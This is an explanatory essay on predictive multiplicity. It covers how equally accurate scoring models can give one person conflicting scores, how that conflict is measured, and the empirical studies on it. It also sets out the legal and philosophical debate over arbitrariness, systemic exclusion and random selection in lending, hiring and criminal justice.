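# Conflicting model scores for one person: randomising, averaging and disclosure as responses

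## What does it mean for one person to have several equally defensible scores?

Predictive multiplicity occurs when several models predict an outcome about equally well overall but give conflicting predictions for some individuals. It can arise wherever an organisation uses past records to estimate something about a person, such as whether a borrower will repay, a defendant will reoffend or a patient will develop heart disease. The organisation typically tries out several candidate models and bases its decisions on one of them. For some people, the decision depends on which model the organisation chose, and the models' overall accuracy gives no reason to prefer one decision over the other.

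When equally defensible models give one person different scores, the decision-maker can keep using a single model, choose one at random, average the scores, correct the models until they agree, apply the most favourable score, tell the person about the conflict, or pass the case to a human. These responses differ in how they affect accuracy, fairness and anyone's ability to hold the decision-maker to account.

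A person applies for a loan from a lender that has five equally accurate models. Each model produces a score, which here is an estimate of the applicant's chance of repaying. The scores are 0.62, 0.58, 0.54, 0.44 and 0.27. The lender approves applicants who score at or above a threshold of 0.50, so this applicant would get the loan under three of the models and be refused under the other two.

The yes-or-no decisions reflect only part of the difference between the scores. Scores of 0.54 and 0.44 lead to opposite decisions, although they are closer together than 0.44 and 0.27, which lead to the same one. A lender with a threshold below all five scores would approve the applicant whichever model it used, even though the models' risk estimates would differ just as much.

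### How equally accurate models come to differ

A scoring model starts as a formula with adjustable numbers called weights. In logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds, the software multiplies each fact about an applicant (income, debts, missed payments) by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a value between 0 and 1. Training means adjusting the weights until the scores fit the known outcomes of past borrowers. The developer then checks the error rate on other borrowers whose records were not used in training.

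This procedure optimises the fit across the whole population. It only weakly constrains any one person's score, because one score among thousands barely affects the overall fit. Models can therefore make the same number of mistakes but about different people.

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, give an example with 100 people in four groups of 25. Everyone in two of the groups has the outcome and nobody in the other two does, in a pattern that no linear model (one that adds up weighted facts) can fully reproduce. The best a linear model can do is get 75 people right. Four different models do this, and each is wrong about a different group. Switching between any two of them changes the prediction for 50 people, and nobody gets the same prediction from all four.

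When two models make opposite yes-or-no predictions about someone, one of them must be wrong, so their conflicts can't outnumber their combined errors. Marx and colleagues state that if the best model errs on a share *e* of people, and another errs on at most ε more, the two conflict on at most 2*e* + ε. In the example of the four groups, *e* is 25% and ε is zero, and the models conflict on 50% of people, the most the bound allows. In the criminal justice data that Marx and colleagues went on to study, the best linear models erred on between 31% and 38% of people, so the bound would allow two models to conflict on more than 60%.

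The same reasoning applies to the loan. Whether or not the applicant would repay, at least two of the five models put them on the wrong side of the threshold. Those models are as accurate overall as the rest because they do better on other applicants.

In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of 80 papers, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) trace the different models to choices that developers make. A developer decides how to clean the data, which facts about a person (features) to include, what type of model to use and how to judge the result. Some of these choices are deliberate, while others follow convention, as when a developer uses a popular type of model without asking whether it suits the task. Others are arbitrary. The usual example is the random seed, a number that fixes the random steps in training. The lender's five models could differ in any of these respects. One might use a slightly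 different sample of past borrowers, another might leave out length of employment, and a third might be a decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions) instead of a weighted sum.

Even random choices in training can matter a good deal. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 neural networks. The networks in each pool differed in only one random element: their starting weights, the order of the training examples, or which parts of the network the software switched off at each step (dropout). On tabular data, the kind a lender holds, varying the starting weights generally caused the most disagreement about individual cases. It also tended to leave the fewest models close to the best accuracy. The number of good models is therefore a poor guide to how much they disagree, because a small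 set can disagree more than a large one.

### Measuring the conflict

To measure conflict, one first has to say which models count as equally good. The usual device is the set of good models, often called the Rashomon set after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. It contains every model whose error is within a chosen tolerance, ε, of the best model's error:

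set of good models = all models *h* with error(*h*) ≤ error(best model) + ε

If ε is one percentage point and the best model errs on 30% of people, the set includes every model that errs on 31% or fewer. The definition also requires a family of models to search, such as all linear models or all decision trees up to a certain size.

Ambiguity describes a whole population. It is the share of people who receive conflicting predictions from at least two models in the set:

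ambiguity = (people about whom at least two models in the set conflict) ÷ (all people)

Marx and colleagues, who introduced ambiguity as a measure, count the people whose prediction differs between the best model and at least one rival. With yes-or-no predictions, this is the same as counting the people about whom any two models conflict, since one of those two must also conflict with the best model. They also measure discrepancy, the largest share of predictions that could change if the decision-maker replaced the best model with a single rival. Discrepancy can never exceed ambiguity, and is often far smaller, because all the changes must come from the same rival.

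Ambiguity treats a person about whom one model in a thousand dissents exactly like a person about whom the models split evenly. The conflict ratio makes up for this. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, who propose it as a tool for reporting under European Union law, define it for one person as the share of models on the minority side. If *n*₁ models in the set favour approval and *n*₀ favour refusal, then

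conflict ratio = min(*n*₁, *n*₀) ÷ (*n*₁ + *n*₀)

The conflict ratio runs from 0, when the models are unanimous, to 0.5, when they split evenly. For the loan applicant, two of the five models are in the minority, so the ratio is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4.

Self-consistency approaches the same question through pairs of models. It is the probability that two models drawn from the set give one person the same prediction, a measure that Frohnapfel and colleagues credit to work by Cooper and colleagues in 2024. Writing *n* for the total number of models, and drawing two different ones,

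self-consistency = [*n*₁(*n*₁ − 1) + *n*₀(*n*₀ − 1)] ÷ [*n*(*n* − 1)]

Five models make ten pairs. The three that favour approval make three agreeing pairs, and the two that favour refusal make one more. The applicant's self-consistency is therefore 4 ÷ 10, which is also 0.4.

The two figures match by coincidence, since they move in opposite directions. If the five models had split four to one, the conflict ratio would fall to 0.2 and self-consistency would rise to 0.6. Three to two is the most even split possible among five models, so the applicant has the highest conflict ratio and the lowest self-consistency possible for a set of this size. In very large sets, self-consistency does not fall below about one half, because two models drawn from an evenly divided set still agree half the time.

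### Conflict between models is different from uncertainty about the outcome

Suppose all five models had given the applicant a score of exactly 0.5. The lender would approve the loan whichever model it used, so the conflict ratio would be 0 and self-consistency would be 1. Yet each score would mean that the applicant was as likely to default as to repay.

Models can also disagree about an applicant who is almost certain to repay, if hardly any past borrower had a similar work history. The records then contain little information about such people, and the models extrapolate differently. Ganesh and colleagues attribute the two situations to different losses of information. The recorded facts may not determine the outcome, in which case data on more borrowers with the same recorded facts won't help, and comparing many models adds little. Or the sample may be too small to reveal a pattern, in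 which case better data or better methods would narrow the gap between the models. They also distinguish multiplicity from statistical variance, which is the sensitivity of one training method to the sample it receives. Multiplicity covers every choice in the modelling process, but only includes models good enough that someone might use them.

The two kinds of doubt become hard to tell apart once a threshold turns scores into decisions. Frohnapfel and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which half the cases lie in a region where positive and negative outcomes are completely mixed. Models that can only output yes or no split evenly over those cases, so the true conflict ratio there is 0.5. Models that output scores could all score the same cases close to 0.5 and hardly disagree. A high conflict ratio may therefore reflect only small differences in scores around the threshold. The loan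 applicant's scores of 0.54 and 0.44 might be an example. The score of 0.27 is harder to explain this way, and a lender who kept only the five decisions would never see it.

Scores of 0.62 and 0.27 can both be defensible estimates of one applicant's chance of repaying, because each can come from a calibrated model. A model is calibrated if its scores match frequencies, so that about 62% of the people it scores at 0.62 go on to repay. The applicant can belong both to a group of borrowers of whom 62% repay and to a different group of whom 27% repay. That person will either repay or not repay once, which is too little evidence to show which group was the right one to use.

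### How common conflict is

The early measurements came from criminal justice. Marx and colleagues studied eight datasets on rearrest and failure to appear in court, including one published in 2016 by the news organisation ProPublica on defendants assessed with COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. For each person, they computed the most accurate linear model that would reverse that person's prediction. They then calculated the share of people for whom that model's accuracy was within one percentage point of the best model's. This share, called ambiguity, was 44% in the COMPAS rearrest data, where a single rival model could change the prediction for 17% of people. Ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53% across the eight datasets.

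These are worst-case figures. The method counts a person if even one good model disagrees, so the 44% includes people about whom nearly all good models agree. For each of them, a developer could have chosen a defensible model that reversed the prediction, but the good models were not necessarily close to an even split, as they were for the loan applicant. In the data on violent rearrest, 72.9% of African-American defendants received conflicting predictions, compared with 37.2% of white defendants.

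Two years later Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, moved from yes-or-no predictions to scores. They computed the lowest and highest score that any good model would give a person. In one constructed example, two models make the same yes-or-no prediction for everybody and do about equally well on three measures of performance, yet one puts a person's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%. They then counted the people in seven real datasets from medicine, lending and criminal justice whose risk could shift by at least 20 percentage points if the best model were replaced by another good one. With a tolerance of 1%, measured here in training loss (a penalty for scores that lie far from the outcomes), the share was 35.3% for a breast cancer dataset, 51.4% for rearrest and 95.8% for sleep apnoea. Switching to any single rival would have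 shifted far fewer people by that much. In the apnoea data the figure was 1.2%, because the models that disagreed sharply with the best one were different for different people.

Frohnapfel and colleagues more recently tested how far such figures depend on exhaustive searches. They returned to the COMPAS data with small decision trees, for which an existing algorithm can list every good model. It listed more than two million trees, with an ambiguity of about 52%. A set of only 500 trees, obtained by ordinary training with varied settings and varied samples of the data, already gave 48%. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to check for conflict without special software. Both figures are close to the older 44%, but they are not evidence of a trend because the studies used different model families and prepared the data differently.

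Neural networks show the same spread. Apicella and colleagues found ambiguity of up to about 50% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, among networks whose accuracy clustered around 86%. On Fashion-MNIST, a simpler collection of pictures of clothes, ambiguity mostly stayed below 20%. Misclassifying these images harms no one, but the results show that conflict is not limited to crime data or simple models. In prison data from Catalonia, however, similarly accurate models disagreed about relatively few people.

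The medical evidence is probably the most striking, because the competing models were already available. A polygenic risk score estimates a person's inherited susceptibility to a disease by adding up the effects of many genetic variants, and hospitals and companies have begun to offer such scores. Abramowitz, Boulier and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Performance and Agreement of Coronary Heart Disease Polygenic Risk Scores*, calculated 48 scores for 171,095 participants in All of Us, a large American research programme. When they added each score in turn to a model of who had the disease, 46 performed almost equally well, differing by no more than 0.02 on two standard measures. Yet 20% of the participants were in the top 5% of risk on at least one of the scores and in the bottom 5% on at least one other.

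That 20% partly reflects the number of scores, since 46 scores give many chances for one to land at each extreme. If the scores were unrelated, the figure would be about 82%, so they do share a good deal of information. The researchers also calculated an intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement that doesn't rise just because more scores are added. Perfect agreement would give 1, and they found 0.373, which they call poor. In two other biobanks, with 41,193 and 53,092 participants, different sets of scores were equivalent, and these also gave conflicting results for individuals. Michael Levin, a cardiologist who co-led the study, said in Penn Medicine's *Study highlights inconsistencies of genetic markers for predicting heart disease* (2024) that one patient could receive very different risk assessments, with consequences for prevention and treatment.

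### What "equally defensible" requires

Each of these percentages depends on the tolerance and on which models the researchers trained, so none is a fixed property of a population in the way that its average age is. The table shows the effect of the tolerance in the breast cancer data of Watson-Daniels and colleagues. It gives the share of people whose risk estimate could shift by at least the stated amount.

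| Shift in the risk estimate | Tolerance 0.5% | Tolerance 1% | Tolerance 2% | Tolerance 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points or more | 55.9% | 82.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 points or more | 10.5% | 35.3% | 77.1% | 100% |
| 30 points or more | 3.1% | 10.3% | 38.3% | 89.6% |
| 40 points or more | 0.0% | 3.3% | 11.7% | 62.9% |

One could report almost any level of conflict from this table by changing the tolerance. A lender could choose a tiny one to play the problem down, or a critic a generous one to exaggerate it. The tolerance therefore needs a justification, and the most natural one is the limit of what can be learned from the data. Marx and colleagues recommend making the tolerance wide enough that the set probably includes whichever model will perform best in use, which a developer can judge from confidence intervals for the error rate.

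In their own COMPAS results, the rival model that changed the most predictions erred on 34.5% of roughly 1,080 test cases, against 33.4% for the best model. The two models conflicted on about 15% of those cases. With that many cases and that rate of conflict, the gap in error has a standard error of around 1.2 percentage points, so a difference of 1.1 points could easily be due to chance and isn't enough to rule out the rival. A lender with millions of past loans could measure the gap much more precisely and might have good reason to set a narrower tolerance.

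Which models count as equally good also depends on how performance is measured. When Watson-Daniels and colleagues defined the good models by how well they ranked patients, instead of by training loss, the share of breast cancer estimates that could shift by 20 points rose from 35% to 45%, though the tolerances also differed, at 0.5% and 1%. Two models may be equivalent for one purpose but not for another. A lender that approves everyone above a threshold needs accuracy around that threshold, while a lender with a fixed number of loans needs a good ranking.

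A search over a narrow range of models will miss conflict. Marx and colleagues also ran the kind of check a busy developer might, fitting 1,100 logistic regressions with different settings to the COMPAS data. These models, all small variations on one method, showed an ambiguity of 10%, against 44% from the exhaustive search. Frohnapfel and colleagues found something similar in their artificial dataset. When they trained 10,000 decision trees on the same sample, the trees behaved alike even in the region where the right answer was a coin toss. Using 200 trees, each trained on its own random resample of the data, they came much closer to the true level of conflict. Variety among the models matters, especially in their training data, so a developer who finds no conflict may simply not have looked very hard.

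The loan applicant's figure of 0.4 is exact only if the five models are the whole set, as the example assumes. If they are a random sample of the models the lender might have trained, two refusals out of five give a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 85% for the share of all those models that would lead to refusal.

Models with the same overall accuracy can differ in how accurate they are for particular groups. If one model does worse than the others for self-employed people, for example, and the applicant is self-employed, that is a reason to discount its score. Before calling five scores for this applicant equally defensible, one should therefore at least check that the models do about equally well on similar people, as far as the data allow. The data are often too limited for a thorough check, because the more closely a group resembles the applicant, the fewer past borrowers it contains.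 This makes the models harder to tell apart, and more computing won't solve the problem.

A decision-maker may also have good reasons other than accuracy for preferring one model. It may be easier to explain or treat demographic groups more evenly. Marx and colleagues support choosing on such grounds when the goals are genuine and not just a way to break the tie. But when they tried this on the COMPAS data, looking for the models with the smallest gap in accuracy between African-Americans and other groups, 102 competing models were still within one point of the best on that criterion.

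## Is it unfair to pick one model and ignore the others?

Organisations usually deploy one model and never check what the others would have predicted. If the lender happens to keep the model that scores the loan applicant at 0.44, it refuses the loan. The applicant may receive a letter listing the main reasons, but neither the applicant nor the loan officer knows that three other equally accurate models would have led to approval.

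Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether an applicant has grounds for complaint when a lender picks one model and ignores the others. Some think every serious refusal needs a justification, and that the existence of rival models removes the usual one. Others think a single careless refusal wrongs nobody, and that the problem starts when other lenders repeat it.

### A refusal that accuracy doesn't justify

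The fullest statement of the complaint comes from Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*. Laid out step by step, their argument is this:

1. A decision as serious as refusing a loan needs a justification.
2. The lender's usual justification is that it used the most accurate model it could get.
3. That is enough only if accuracy leaves the lender no choice of model.
4. Accuracy does leave a choice, because several models are equally accurate.
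5. At least one of them would have led to approval for this applicant.
6. The lender therefore needs some further reason for using a model that led to refusal.

More accurate models won't necessarily conflict less. Black and colleagues prove that models must agree as their error approaches the lowest possible with the available facts, provided outcomes are more predictable than a coin toss. Models in use are far from that limit. The complex models that get closer to it also tend to be more sensitive to random choices in training, so greater accuracy can increase the conflict.

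The complaint is persuasive only when the rival is a model that someone might reasonably have built and used. Black and colleagues acknowledge that, in theory, an equally accurate model that reverses the prediction exists for anybody. One could copy the lender's model and change its output for a single person, which would make no noticeable difference to its accuracy across thousands of borrowers. If that copy counted as a rival, everyone the lender had ever refused could make the same complaint, including people almost certain to default. The loan applicant's complaint clearly qualifies, because three of the five models are rivals that someone might reasonably have built and used.

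American law partly supports the demand for a justification. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act both require lenders to tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. But Black and colleagues point out that this is only a duty to explain the decision. A lender has to justify how it makes decisions only if someone shows that its method falls more heavily on a group protected by discrimination law, such as women or a racial minority. A letter to the applicant could therefore accurately explain how one model produced the score of 0.44 without mentioning that the lender could just as well have used another model.

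Black and colleagues also distinguish an arbitrary choice from a random one. A choice is arbitrary if nobody thought about it, perhaps because nobody knew there was a choice to make, as when a developer keeps whichever model the default settings produce. It is random if someone deliberately left it to chance, as when a lender compares five models, finds no reason to prefer one and rolls a die.

The applicant's chances could be exactly the same either way, but the lender who rolled the die can explain why it did so, and someone else can dispute the reason. Black and colleagues quote the legal scholars Perry and Zarsky, who write that "the decision to opt for chance must be reasoned." The distinction is therefore more about accountability than outcomes, and it leaves open whether fairness ever requires a lottery.

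### Why one careless refusal may wrong nobody

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) reject the idea that a private lender owes each applicant a non-arbitrary decision. They think the most plausible meaning of "arbitrary" is that the decision doesn't serve the lender's own aims. It can't mean that the lender follows no rule, because a model is a rule. On their reading, a lender that wants to make money acts arbitrarily if the evidence suggests that another method would earn it more. One mistaken refusal doesn't show that another method would earn more, since every method produces mistakes.

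On that reading, the applicant is claiming that the lender has a duty to serve its own interests. Creel and Hellman find this claim very odd. People affected by a business can ask it to consider their interests, but they have no general right to have it pursue its own interests efficiently. An employer who interviews only candidates with purple shoelaces is being foolish, but on this view the foolishness alone doesn't wrong the other candidates.

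A lender with five equally accurate models seems even less open to complaint, because any of the five serves its aims equally well. If applicants have no right to a good method, it is hard to see how they could have a right to a reason for choosing between equally good ones. An applicant might object that a lender should treat like cases alike, and point to someone equally likely to repay who got a loan. Creel and Hellman answer that people are alike only relative to some purpose, which here is finding people who will repay. Failing to treat them alike just means serving that purpose less well than the lender could, and Creel and Hellman have already rejected that complaint.

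Creel and Hellman do allow exceptions. A lender that announces its criteria and then uses different ones may break a promise or mislead people who relied on the announcement. Refusing someone because of race is wrong whether or not it is arbitrary. In criminal justice, so much is at stake for the defendant that the state has a duty to be accurate. Creel and Hellman think the laws that make lenders explain refusals have other purposes. An explanation can expose a forbidden reason, show applicants what to improve, or let someone correct a false record of bankruptcy.

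The legal scholar Pauline Kim, whose work Black and colleagues discuss, argues that if there is no single correct model, there is no baseline from which to say that someone has lost out. Nobody is entitled to have a lender choose one model over an equally accurate alternative, and a person who would have got a job under a different model can't claim that the developer took it away. Kim makes this argument in defence of developers who pick a model because it reduces disparities between groups.

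Black and colleagues agree that accuracy entitles nobody to a particular prediction, but add that it doesn't force one on anybody either. Kim's point doesn't really defeat their complaint, because the applicant may have no right to the model that gives 0.62 and still have a right to expect the lender to choose between the models with some care.

Many legal scholars go further and want protections modelled on due process (the procedural rights a person has against the state) even for a single decision by a private company. Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale cite a study of 500,000 files in which the three American credit bureaus gave 29% of people scores that were 50 or more points apart. They argue that a substantial share of these assessments must be arbitrary unless the bureaus had different aims. Black and colleagues attribute much of the gap to predictive multiplicity, assuming that the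 bureaus hold similar information and are about equally accurate. Any differences between the bureaus' records would explain some of the gap without predictive multiplicity.

Differences between credit bureaus' scores can also protect people. Someone with a poor score at one bureau may have a good one at another, and can look for a lender that uses it. Making decisions more consistent across a sector can therefore make mistakes harder to escape. If the bureaus all adopted one model, Citron and Pasquale's evidence of arbitrariness would disappear, but a person whom that model misjudged could no longer look for a lender that used a different score.

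### One lender, one state agency, one vendor

How much this matters depends on what other opportunities the person has. In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) use the legal theorist Joseph Fishkin's concept of a bottleneck, a decision that people must get past to reach an opportunity. A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and opportunities and is strict, meaning that failing it rules a person out instead of just counting against them. Jain and colleagues argue that a severe bottleneck can undermine equal opportunity even when it is well justified, or "legitimate" in Fishkin's terms.

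A single lender in a competitive market is a strict bottleneck for its own loans but not for credit in general. Creel and Hellman's position is most convincing here, since an applicant rejected through a careless choice of model only has to apply elsewhere and perhaps accept a slightly worse rate. Kim's point also holds, because the applicant had no claim to approval. Black and colleagues would still ask the lender why it chose that model, which seems a modest request when comparing a few models takes so little effort. But all this assumes that other lenders would assess the applicant differently.

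A state agency with a monopoly is different because there is no second agency with a different model, so one unexamined choice of model applies to everyone. Creel and Hellman focus on lending and hiring, but their reasoning applies here too, because they are concerned with how much a person is shut out of and how important it is. The due-process objection is also strongest in this case, since due process exists to restrain the state.

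*Forks Over Knives* (2020) describes *State v. Gordon*, a case that reached the Supreme Court of Iowa. The pre-sentencing report gave the defendant's risk of sexual reoffending as high on one tool, SOTIPS, and as average on another, STATIC-99R. The labels aren't strictly comparable, because SOTIPS has three risk categories and STATIC-99R has five. Even so, a court that saw only one result would not have known that the other conflicted with it.

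Random selection is an awkward remedy for a state agency. Black and colleagues prefer the models' majority verdict to a random draw for centralised decisions, and note that governments have a special legal burden to decide consistently. A draw would also help less here than in a market. It would spread the mistakes over different people, but a person who gets only one draw would still have no other decision-maker to turn to.

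If many lenders buy the same model from one vendor, each can truthfully say that it is one lender among many and owes applicants no more than a lone lender does. But together they shut people out as completely as a state monopoly would. If the vendor supplies the model that gives the applicant 0.44, every lender refuses. If five lenders each used a different one of the five models, three would approve. Creel and Hellman think the real wrong is this kind of repeated refusal, which they call systemic exclusion.

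### Shut out everywhere

Creel and Hellman argue that exclusion from most jobs or most credit restricts a person's life in ways that many moral theories condemn, including those concerned with freedom, the worst off or social hierarchy. The harm is the same whether or not the shared model is arbitrary. Arbitrariness matters only because such a serious harm needs a justification, and an arbitrary model can't provide one. Even a rational model may not justify the harm, because it is rational only in the sense that it serves the lenders' aims.

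They would like the law to stop one company's algorithms from dominating a sector, but doubt that this would be enough. Different vendors' models may have the same quirks if they are trained on the same data. If the few people in a widely used dataset who went to Williams College all happened to default, Williams graduates could have trouble borrowing from anyone. Ganesh and colleagues note that systems also tend to behave alike when developers choose by convention.

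Creel and Hellman recommend keeping a pool of good models and drawing one at random for each decision. They imagine 1,000 job applicants, ten of whom are well qualified. One model finds nine of the ten but misses Juan, and another is just as accurate but misses Alice. If every employer used the first model, Juan would never make a shortlist, however many jobs he applied for. With random draws, Juan and Alice would each make some shortlists, and the employers would lose little or no accuracy.

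To find out how common systemic exclusion is, one has to separate it from ordinary bad luck, because some people will fail everywhere by chance. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, do this by dividing the observed rate by the rate one would expect if the decisions were unrelated:

homogenisation = (share of people who fail with every decision-maker) ÷ (product of the decision-makers' failure rates)

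Suppose two employers each reject half of all applicants. If their decisions were unrelated, a quarter of applicants would be rejected by both. If they rejected the same half, the ratio of the actual share rejected by both to the share expected by chance would be 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 2. A ratio of 1 means no more overlap than chance would produce.

The experiments counted a wrong prediction as a failure. Each model predicted something different about the same people, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. In one arrangement, all the models learned from the same people's records. In the other, each model learned from different people drawn from the same population. The error rates were almost identical, but sharing records made the models fail the same individuals more often in most tests. In the census data, the models showed little tendency to fail the same racial groups, so an audit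 that only compared groups would have missed the problem.

Sharing a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks) had less predictable effects. On photographs of celebrities, models built from a shared foundation model gave less homogeneous results than models trained from scratch, although the researchers had expected the opposite. With text, homogeneity depended on the method of adaptation and was highest when the shared model was left unchanged.

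These were laboratory tests on public datasets. Four years later, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined actual use, in about 4 million applications to 156 employers that all used one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position turned their results into a score. An applicant who scored below 0.5 got a "do not recommend", which usually meant no human looked at the application.

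Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten. On average, 41.8% of applications were unsuccessful at this stage. If each application had independently had that chance of failing, only about one person in 6,000 would have failed all ten. This benchmark is rough because some positions were much harder to get than others, but the researchers also found more people rejected everywhere than chance would explain. In their simulations, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

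Some of that overlap may be legitimate. Employers looking for similar qualities should often turn down the same people, and the study didn't test whether the games predict performance at work. It compares its results with an earlier study that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large firms, where the rate of total rejection was very close to what independent decisions would produce. But those applicants were fictitious, and real people probably differ more in ways that employers would agree about, so the comparison may exaggerate the vendor's effect. The simulations also showed that every applicant, including the 4% who were rejected everywhere they applied, would have got a recommendation from at least one pymetrics model if they had applied for every position.

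Language models raise the same concern even when employers choose different ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simulation in which 20 firms each interview their top quarter of applicants. If the firms' preferences were unrelated, about 0.3% of applicants would be expected to get no interviews. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same ranking, 75% would get none. Variety among vendors therefore greatly reduces exclusion, but leaves far more of it than unrelated judgements would. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) also links correlated biases in language models to unequal rates of systemic exclusion in hiring.

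Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the worry about exclusion is largely mistaken, at least for jobs. (Raghavan also co-wrote *Model Multiplicity*.) If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will miss out whether or not the firms share an algorithm, although using several algorithms can change which ten. In their smallest example, two firms hire one each from three candidates. If a single random ranking decides both jobs, a given candidate comes last, and misses out, in 2 of the 6 possible rankings. If each firm has its own random ranking, the candidate misses out in 12 of the 36 possible pairs, which is also one third.

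Hedden and Raghavan concede that their objection doesn't hold if firms hire everyone who scores above a fixed threshold. More varied algorithms would then get more people hired, but only because there would be more jobs, which they see no reason to expect. A lender with a threshold of 0.50 and enough capital, however, can lend to everyone above it, so more varied models would mean that more people could borrow from somebody. Some of those extra borrowers would default, but the case against a shared model still holds for this kind of lending. It is weaker where the number of loans is fixed.

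Hedden and Raghavan also mention that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when one algorithm determines the outcomes than when it arises from the interaction of many.

### Keeping one model for a stated reason

A lender can answer the original complaint and keep its single model, but it needs a reason besides accuracy for choosing that model. Black and colleagues recommend that developers write down a set of requirements, called a meta-rule, and consider only models that meet them. A lender's meta-rule might require that a model be more than 95% accurate, use only recent banking activity, and identify good borrowers at nearly equal rates across demographic groups. The developer should also record the reasons for each requirement and the time and money spent on the search.

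The rule has to cover results as well as methods. Black and colleagues cite a demonstration in which two credit models made exactly the same predictions, though one relied on gender and the other on income and tax payments. A lender could satisfy a rule against using gender by switching from the first model to the second, without changing any decisions.

How much a deliberate choice can achieve is partly an empirical question, which Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, investigated on three standard datasets. They first estimated each person's chance, *p*, of a positive outcome. The best guess is "yes" if *p* is above 0.5 and "no" otherwise. Reversing the guess for one person lowers the expected number of correct predictions by

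cost of a reversal = |2*p* − 1|

Reversing a prediction adds almost no expected error when *p* is close to 0.5, but much more when *p* is close to 0 or 1. A model belongs to the set of good models if its reversals, averaged over everybody, add no more expected error than the tolerance allows. To find the model with the smallest gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions, Dai and colleagues made the reversals that narrowed the gap with the least added error, until the gap closed or they reached the tolerance. They compared the resulting model with 950 models drawn at random from the set.

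In a German credit dataset and a health dataset, the deliberate search eliminated the gap while reducing accuracy by less than half a percentage point. In the Adult dataset, drawn from census records, eliminating the gap reduced accuracy by slightly more than two points. Models drawn at random had much larger gaps. A lender that looks only at accuracy is therefore very unlikely to choose the fairest model by chance.

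Choosing a model to close a gap between groups changes some people's decisions, and Dai and colleagues are troubled by whose. In the German data, removing the gap in approval rates between men and women reversed the prediction for 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men, while a random model with the same tolerance reversed it for 6.2% of women and 5.1% of men. Dai and colleagues see this as unequal exposure to arbitrary decisions. But their method closes the gap by turning refusals into approvals in the group with the lower approval rate and approvals into refusals in the other, so the women's reversals are in their favour. The people most likely to object are the 3.3% of men. Kim would reply that these men were never entitled to be scored by the other model.

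The method is of limited use to a lender because it treats one model's estimates as the true chances, when those estimates may be what is in dispute. For the loan applicant, reversing the decision that a score supports would lower the chance of a correct decision by 0.08 if the score of 0.54 is right, and by 0.46 if the score of 0.27 is right. The overall results barely changed when Dai and colleagues used a different kind of model to estimate the chances, but that doesn't show how large the loss would be for any one person.

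The method also amounts to setting different thresholds for men and women, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from considering sex. A lender could instead train many models without using sex and keep the one with the smallest gap. In the German data, with a tolerance of two percentage points, the best of 40 random models would have a gap about 46% smaller than the most accurate model's. But in the health data, random draws from the full set helped little, though a search among linear models did better.

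Under the American doctrine of disparate impact, a lender may be liable for a practice that disadvantages a protected group if a less discriminatory alternative would serve its business equally well. This gives lenders a reason to look for such alternatives. Dai and colleagues note that Executive Order 14281 directs federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases lower priority, but they maintain that the written law and the threat of liability remain. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical about searching the set of good models. They argue that, given how decision-makers allocate resources, it may not reduce discrimination and homogenisation as much as it appears to.

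A second criterion may still leave many models, as it did in the COMPAS data, and Black and colleagues expect the same of most rules for choosing among models. If the lender's rule leaves both the model that gives the applicant 0.54 and the one that gives 0.44, the lender still needs a way to decide. Black and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of the remaining models or drawing one at random.

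## When does fairness call for a random draw?

The philosopher John Broome distinguishes draws that merely end a deliberation from draws that fairness requires. In his example, people who toss a coin to choose between restaurants aren't trying to be fair to the restaurants. A lender with two equally good models could likewise toss a coin simply because it has to use one of them.

Veldhuijzen (2022), in *The Fairness of Lotteries*, lists other practical advantages that Broome acknowledges: draws are cheap and quick, spare officials agonising choices, make rejection easier to accept, and leave less room for favouritism. For Broome, none of these advantages makes a draw fair. His own explanation of why a draw can be fair, in the 1990 essay "Fairness", depends on what he calls claims.

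### Claims and chances

A claim is a reason to give someone a good, where giving it is a duty owed to that person. A patient with kidney failure has a claim to a donor kidney. If the patient runs a business, saving the employees' jobs may be another reason to provide the kidney, but it isn't part of the patient's claim because the hospital doesn't owe it to the patient. Claims can come from need, desert, gratitude or an agreement, and Broome offers no complete list. Need alone is not always enough. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, gives the example of a cook who needs an onion. The cook may have a claim on a neighbour he has helped, but not on everyone who owns an onion.

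Rights, at least in the strict sense, override benefits of any size. Hooker (2005), in *Fairness*, describes a sleeping patient whose liver would do more good in somebody else. If the patient has a right to the liver, it may not be taken. Benefits are simply added up. If two hikers have headaches and there is one aspirin, the hiker with the worse headache should get it, and the other is owed nothing more. Broome places claims between rights and benefits. A claim can go unmet without anyone having acted wrongly overall, but a stronger claim doesn't cancel it. His principle is that "claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength."

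Broome thinks fairness is purely comparative. A hospital treats two people with equal claims fairly if it gives them equal amounts, even if it gives both of them nothing. Broome also thinks people should have their claims met where possible, so fairness alone doesn't make it right to give them nothing. He treats meeting claims as a separate requirement, and fairness as only one good among several.

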